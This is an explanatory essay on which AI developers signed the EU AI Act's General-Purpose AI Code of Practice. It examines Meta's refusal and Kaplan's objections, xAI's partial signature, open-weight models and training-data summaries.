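xAI is now SpaceX's AI unit and goes by the name SpaceXAI, as Peers reports in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*. The August training summary names the provider as SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC", while the Grok 4.6 model card from SpaceXAI calls the new name a trading name of xAI LLC. The documents disagree about whether the legal name has changed, but both describe the same company, so the signature should still bind it. The European Commission still listed xAI as a signatory of the one chapter on 9 September 2026.

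In the training summary, SpaceXAI answers "No" when asked whether it has signed the code. The question describes a code with commitments on copyright opt-outs, which are in a chapter xAI never signed, so the answer does not mean that the company has withdrawn.

It is unclear whether xAI belongs to the Signatory Taskforce, which signatories can choose to join. The Commission lists the members in the Vademecum, the document that sets out the taskforce's rules.

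## Meta's refusal, and the companies that are absent without a public reason

Meta refused to sign any of the code's three chapters. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final code. He wrote on LinkedIn that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (ITPro, *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*).

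Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes Kaplan as writing that the code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that this over-reach would "throttle" the most advanced AI models in Europe and hold back European firms that build products on them. He did not name any of the measures he objected to.

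### Earlier objections and the business letter

Kaplan attacked the code long before it was final, calling it "unworkable and infeasible" at a Meta event in Brussels on 4 February 2025. He said it created "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models" (Stieffatre, 2025, *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”*). A month earlier, eight digital industry lobbies had told the Commission that the code would add requirements the Act does not contain. Google thought the final text was better than the drafts, but Meta's complaint stayed much the same.

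In July Kaplan said that Meta shared the concerns of European businesses, referring to an open letter from the heads of 46 large companies, forums and associations. They had sent it earlier that month to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and several commissioners. heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* names Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mistral among the companies. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group, published the letter under the title "Stop the Clock".

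The signatories wanted a two-year pause on both the duties for general-purpose models and the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which were due a year later, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act*. The Commission refused and kept to the legal deadlines, ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* reported.

The letter supports Meta less than Kaplan suggested. Its signatories asked for more time to apply a binding law, and they wrote before the final code came out. One of them, Mistral, later signed the code.

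### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan's first complaint was stronger when he made it than two weeks later. In mid-July nobody knew whether the Commission and the AI Board would accept the code, and the Commission published its guidelines on the scope of the rules only on the day he refused. The adequacy assessment of 1 August settled whether the code would be accepted.

In October 2026, more than a year after companies began signing the code, the European Commission published a legal study on how providers should interpret the commitment on who is responsible for systemic risk. According to the study, clarification is most needed in the measure that divides responsibility into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

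Because Meta refused to sign the code, it has to work out for itself what the Act means by adequate cybersecurity or sufficient testing, and then persuade the AI Office that its interpretation is right. In July 2025, the Commission promised signatories more legal certainty and warned that other companies might face more scrutiny.

A better argument for refusing, which Kaplan did not make, is that a company that signs the code and falls short might end up worse off than one that never signed. Signatories make promises that go beyond the wording of the Act, and the Commission must take those promises into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these rules, so the size of the risk is unknown.

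### Measures that go beyond the Act

It is easy to find places where the code is more demanding than the text of Articles 53 and 55.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The provider evaluates its model, including through adversarial testing | Independent evaluators test it too, with some exceptions |
| Serious incidents | A report "without undue delay" | Deadlines counted in days |
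| Responsibility inside the company | Nothing specific | Four defined responsibilities, resources for the people who hold them, and a healthy risk culture |
| Copyright | A policy for complying with EU law, including opt-outs | A contact point for complaints, safeguards against infringing output, and the exclusion of piracy sites |

Some of these additions make existing duties more specific, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. Article 56 calls for concrete commitments, and a code that only repeated the Act would be useless. Other additions are hard to find in the Act even by implication, such as a healthy risk culture in Article 55 or a contact point for complaints in Article 53.

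The Act's recitals mention independent external testing as an option, but Article 55 does not require it. A regulator could still reasonably ask for more than a company's own tests, because the company has an interest in a good result.

Kaplan was therefore right that the code contains things the Act does not, although "far beyond" is an exaggeration for much of it. Formally, the code cannot extend anyone's legal duties, because it is voluntary and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

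In practice the line is less clear. In its first formal requests, the AI Office asked about outside evaluators' access to models. If Mätzler is right that the office expects non-signatories to match the three chapters in another way, a company that rejected the code may still have to explain why it has no outside evaluators. That makes Kaplan's complaint more persuasive than it was in 2025, but it also weakens the case for refusing, because refusing would not free Meta from the measures it dislikes.

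Objections to particular measures also don't explain why Meta refused the whole Code, because it could have signed a single chapter, as xAI did. The Transparency chapter, for example, stays fairly close to the Act.

Meta's refusal may reflect its attitude to voluntary EU schemes more than the strictness of this one. Meta had also stayed out of the AI Pact, an earlier voluntary scheme connected with the Act. About 100 companies joined the pact, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Pulse Z, a European media outlet, welcomed Meta's refusal as evidence that the code "wasn't entirely bent to industry interests". That argument has some merit, because companies would have little reason to refuse a code that required nothing of them.

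### The effect on models and European companies

Kaplan's prediction about frontier models, the most advanced ones, has not come true in any obvious way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code and have kept releasing their newest models in the EU. Meta put Muse Spark, the first of its new family of models, on the EU market on 8 April 2026, the same day it announced the model's safety report. The code may still have had a smaller effect, such as delaying a model by some weeks or leading a company to leave out a feature.

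Kaplan's prediction about European companies is weaker still. The code does not bind a company that only builds products on someone else's model. The Transparency chapter should give that company better information about the model and answers to its questions within a fixed time. The company could still be worse off if developers passed on their compliance costs or kept their best models out of Europe, but Kaplan offered no evidence of either.

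### Open weights and the limits of the exemption

When Kaplan refused to sign, Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published the weights of its main models, the Llama family. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change it.

Publishing a model's weights makes several of the code's safety measures difficult to apply. The code calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them, and for the company to keep monitoring the model after release. A developer can watch for misuse, repair a faulty safeguard or switch the model off if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights, and users can retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

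But the difficulty also comes from the Act itself, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they publish the weights. The code is lenient toward less capable open models because its documentation commitment has the same open-source exemption as the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Kaplan's "unnecessary hurdles" would therefore mostly affect the largest open models, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

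It was also doubtful whether Llama qualified as open source. City AM's *Meta* reported that critics accused Meta of "open source washing" because Llama's licence let people use the model but not compete with Meta. In August 2026, Meta instead published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a smaller model, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, noted that all of Meta's earlier open releases had used a Llama licence and that Apache 2.0 places almost no restrictions on commercial use.

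Glimmer is a good candidate for the exemption. Meta says the model falls below its own definition of frontier AI and rates its risks as moderate or lower, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*. Glimmer is probably too small to count as a model with systemic risk under the Act, though Meta's definition does not decide this. The exemption covers only the documentation for authorities and downstream developers, so Meta still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data for Glimmer.

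Among Meta's larger models, however, the first Muse Spark was closed. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided about 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Muse Wonder followed in October. Meta says it matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal work, but did not say whether it would publish the weights.

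The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a model that competes with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly carries such risk. If so, publishing the weights of Muse Wonder would leave Meta with all the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and make some of them harder to meet. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, therefore overstates the effect of this choice in writing that it decides what Meta must do under the Act.

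### What Meta has disclosed about its own route

Meta has not reversed its refusal to sign the code. The European Commission did not list it among the signatories on 9 September 2026. The Commission cautions that new signatures can take time to appear, but Meta has not announced one. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark, Meta also answered "No" when asked whether it was a signatory.

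Meta still had to publish that summary on the AI Office's template, which the Act makes mandatory, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The summary reports more than ten trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data, for each of text, images and video, and audio. It also discloses that Meta trained the model on data from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with the AI.

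The summary is much less informative about copyright. The template includes questions about which crawlers the company used, which websites they mainly visited and which opt-outs they respected. Meta answers by referring to a page for web developers, which it says it may update. A publisher therefore cannot tell from the summary what Meta's crawlers did when they collected the data for Muse Spark.

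The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gave the document a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's Claude models received the same grades, and OpenAI's did only slightly better. By early December 2026, the lab had identified 46 models that seemed to need a summary but did not have one, all from companies that signed the whole code. The lab calls this analysis preliminary, and its lists leave out some developers and models, including Muse Wonder. Still, there is no sign that Meta does worse than the signatories on this duty, which the code does not cover.

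Meta has published its own safety rules in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It announced them in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), together with a safety report on Muse Spark. The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code also requires companies to consider radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation.

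Meta leaves itself more discretion than the code would allow. It brings in outside experts "where appropriate" and reports critical incidents "as appropriate", whereas signatories must justify not using independent evaluators and report incidents by fixed deadlines. But Meta also promises to publish a report on every frontier release, with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. This may tell the public more than the code would have guaranteed.

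Parts of Meta's framework resemble the code's measures on responsibility, which are hard to find in the Act. Meta names the executives responsible for managing risk and promises them enough "human, financial, and computational resources", and the code lists the same kinds of resources. Such commitments are common in risk management, so the similarity does not prove that Meta copied the code. But it does suggest that Meta will accept some of the code's measures if it can set the terms itself.

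None of this fully explains how Meta complies with Articles 53 and 55. Meta may have given the AI Office a full explanation privately, but it has not published a comparison of its measures with the code.

### The Muse agent and the threat of scrutiny

On 7 December 2026, Meta announced the EU launch of its Muse agent in *Meet Muse* (2026). The agent works across a user's connected accounts to carry out tasks such as booking a trip. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), it is open to adults on phones and the web, and users choose what it can read. A separate setting controls whether Meta can use their conversations to improve its models.

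Meta refused the code but still launched its agent, a major AI product, in the EU four months after enforcement began. The agent reached Europe later than its first market, where Meta launched it in September. But Meta did not launch it in Britain until November, and the AI Act does not apply there, so the Act is unlikely to explain most of the delay.

Before the British launch of Meta Muse, the UK's data protection regulator spoke to Meta about its duties. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme concerning British data protection law, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). In a competition case, the European Commission has also ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

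There is no public record of the Commission subjecting Meta to the closer scrutiny under the AI Act that it threatened for companies outside the code. Meta may have received one of the formal requests in August, but the Commission did not tell Euractiv who the recipients were. The developers that the Commission has publicly pressed about safety are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. Their incidents seem to have influenced the Commission more than the fact that they had signed.

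### Companies that have given no reason

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Apple are also missing from the Commission's list. None is known to have explained why, so it would be wrong to count them with Meta as companies that refused. They may have decided against the code, postponed a decision or signed without agreeing to be listed.

Apple also stayed out of the AI Pact, and the European Audiovisual Observatory described the company as sceptical about the EU's new AI laws. This is only weak evidence of why Apple is absent from the Code, because the Pact was a different document and Apple's reasons may have changed.

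The Chinese developers were slow to publish even the training summaries that the Act requires. In early August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. It listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei among those that had recently released models. This gives some support to Kaplan's complaint about hurdles for "Western" models, because the Act applies equally to Chinese companies but burdens only the companies that comply.

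By early December the lab had also found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The copyright requests that the Commission sent in late August to companies without a summary may have helped bring these about. The lab still didn't list a summary from Alibaba or Apple as either published or missing.

Some Western developers are absent as well. NVIDIA, Adobe, Midjourney and the start-up Thinking Machines have published training summaries, but the Commission does not list them as signatories. The template for these summaries requires each provider to state whether it has signed the code, so a summary can confirm that a company has not. The template does not require a reason.
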